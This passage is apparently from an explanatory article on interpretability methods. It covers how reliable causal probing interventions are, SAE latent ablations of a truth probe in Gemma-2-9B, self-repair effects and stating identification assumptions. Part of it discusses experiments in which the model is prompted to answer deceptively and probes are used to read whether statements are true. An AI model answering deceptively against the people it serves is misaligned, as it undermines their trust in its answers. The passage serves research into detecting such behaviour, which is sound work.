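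*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both problems on a scale from 0 to 1. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the targeted property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. The paper measures both with separate probes, trained on different data. When the targeted property was whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity in BERT's last layer. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but moves the activation to the opposite side (for example, from singular to plural), scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

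Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so an activation with that information removed doesn't correspond to any possible input. The probes used to evaluate the edited activation weren't trained on anything like it, so INLP's low score may be partly due to probe error.

### Which latents carry the truth probe's effect?

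Tiwari and colleagues ablated the latents behind a truth probe. The probe reads layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct at the end of a prompt that instructs the model to answer deceptively. The dataset had 1,600 statements on topics such as cities, inventors and Spanish translations, in both plain and negated forms. Deleting the probe's whole direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the direction has some effect on behaviour. The researchers wanted to know which latents were responsible for that effect.

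They ranked the latents in two ways. One ranking used alignment with the probe, |*w*·*d*ᵢ|. The other used the sensitivity of the model's output. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the margin *M* is the score of "True" minus the score of "False". Sensitivity is the average over statements of

|∂*M*/∂*f*ᵢ|

which measures how fast the margin changes when latent *i* changes slightly.

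The rankings had little in common. They shared 2 of their top 16 latents, 7 of their top 50, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200, which is 11% to 14% each time. This is still far more than chance, which would give about 2 shared latents in the top 200.

Next, they ablated latents near the top of both rankings (shared), latents near the top of the alignment ranking only (probe-only), and random latents. Ablating 16 shared latents flipped the model's answer between "True" and "False" on 13.0% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped 26.9%. Equally large probe-only sets flipped about 6% and random sets 1%. Ablating probe-only latents changed the readout more, with a relative change of 0.24 compared with 0.05 for shared ones.

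The order stayed the same when they repeated the experiment on five resamples of the data with 23 shared latents. The flip rates averaged 10.5% for shared, 5.9% for probe-only and 1.0% for random latents. When they chose the probe direction and the latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. With 800 test statements, this 3.7 percentage point gap between shared and probe-only latents is probably real, but it is much smaller than in the headline figures.

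The most informative comparison uses a set of latents that they chose without looking at the model's output. They gave each latent a mask weight *a*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights so that the sum of *a*ᵢ*f*ᵢ(*w*·*d*ᵢ) matched the probe's readout, with a penalty on the total weight. This method accounts for how active each latent is. The table compares the 16 latents with the highest mask weights to other sets of 16, averaged over five runs.

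| Latents ablated | Answers flipped | Relative change in readout |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mask weights | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest output sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The masked latents changed the readout most and flipped the most answers, almost as many as deleting the whole probe direction. The title *Decodability is Not Causality* therefore overstates this result, since the latents that contribute most to the readout do affect the model's answers. Only three of the masked latents were among the 16 best aligned. Alignment is a poor guide to them because it ignores how much a latent varies, as with the rare latent A and Emneby and colleagues' quiet directions.

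### Reasons for caution

The comparison between shared and probe-only latents is partly circular because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared latents for their effect on the True/False margin, then tested whether ablating them changed the sign of that margin. Testing on new statements doesn't remove the advantage this gives the shared latents. Sensitivity alone can't explain the result, though, because the most sensitive latents flipped only 5.4% of answers.

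Tiwari and colleagues suggest that shared latents do better because they are both active and aligned. This explanation is doubtful because neither ranking is based on how active a latent is. A useful comparison would be to rank latents by their activation multiplied by the slope of the margin. This product approximates the effect of ablating each latent.

The random sets are also a weak control. SAE latents are inactive on most inputs, so ablating 16 random ones removes almost nothing, as the tiny change in the readout confirms. The best-aligned latents are a better control for the size of the edit. Ablating them removed 13.9% of the activation's length but flipped half as many answers as ablating the shared latents, which removed 5.7%.

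The flips also went mostly in one direction. In a run on 800 statements, ablating the shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but the flip rate was also higher for "True" answers (12%) than for "False" answers (4%). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so the ablation didn't make the model more honest. The latents may carry evidence that a statement is true, as Tiwari and colleagues believe, or they may partly carry a tendency to say "True".

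The SAE's normalised reconstruction error was 0.21, so ablating latents could not affect roughly a fifth of the activation (measured by squared length). The study also covers only one main task, on one layer of one model with one SAE. Even within that task, the results varied a lot between categories. In a separate test with 70 statements per category, ablating the shared latents flipped 24% of answers about Spanish translations and none about classes of animals.

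### What an ablation can miss

A model may use a feature and still behave normally without it, because something else has the same effect. In the earlier example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where either *A* or *B* is enough for an output of 1, setting only one of them to 0 doesn't change the output when both are 1. Ablating both is then the only way to see that they matter. An SAE has far too many pairs of latents to test them all.

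The effects of latents in a set can also cancel out. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated more and more shared latents, the flip rate rose to 31% with 96 latents, then fell to 10% with all 126. The last 30 pushed the margin in the opposite direction.

Language models also seem to compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, caused another layer to make up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect from ablating a single attention head, one of the parallel units in such a layer. The compensation is imperfect and noisy, but it can hide the importance of the ablated part.

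Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied True/False answers in four language models, including the one Tiwari and colleagues used. Some later components always counteract the signal from an earlier one, in proportion to its strength. Suppose a feature adds 4 to the margin for the correct answer, and a later component subtracts 1 as a result. Ablating the feature removes both effects, so the margin falls by only 3. The later component looks like a backup, although it was already active before the ablation.

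To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variance at other strengths, depending on the model. But they tested only components whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so other kinds of self-repair may work differently.

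Their work also shows that setting a feature to zero can do more than remove information. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Replacing both values with 4 removes the difference, but replacing both with 0 also makes each statement look less true than an ordinary false one. Tiwari and colleagues set latents to zero in their ablation, which could be one reason most of their flips went towards "False".

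The latent may also never be zero in that context. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common interventions produce activations unlike the model's normal ones. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

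They built a small network in which class A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, while class B inputs activate neither. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B activation makes the network answer "A". But for one of the two B inputs, that answer comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates. The edit then works through a pathway the network never uses, even though the result seems to confirm how the network recognises class A. In a second example, an edit that looks harmless in one context changes the answer in another.

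Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. This rules out severe damage to the model, but the network with the silent unit would pass the same check.

### Stating the assumptions

A large ablation effect shows that something changed, but concluding that the proposed mechanism explains the change requires further assumptions, called identification assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state these assumptions whenever they make causal claims.

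They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and which strategy supports it. Authors should then list their assumptions, test at least one of them or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu looked at ten well-known papers and found no section dedicated to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A larger audit of 30 papers also found none, but this adds little evidence because its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to reveal such a section. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure. The case for the proposal depends much more on the logic of causal claims than on these counts.

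For probing with ablation, Lin and Liu name three assumptions. The table applies them to the truth probe, with a possible test for each.

| Assumption | Meaning for the truth probe | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal locality | A few latents carry most of the effect | Compare ablating them with deleting the whole probe direction |
| Intervention completeness | The ablation removes all the truth information it targets | Train a new truth probe on the edited activations |
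| Behavioural sufficiency | Flipped answers reflect truth and not a habit of saying "True" | Set the latents to their average instead of zero, and count flips in both directions |

Tiwari and colleagues ran the comparison in the first row. The 16 shared latents flipped two thirds as many answers as the whole direction, which is some evidence for locality in this setting. Even if they had flipped none, the model might still have used truth information spread over hundreds of other latents.
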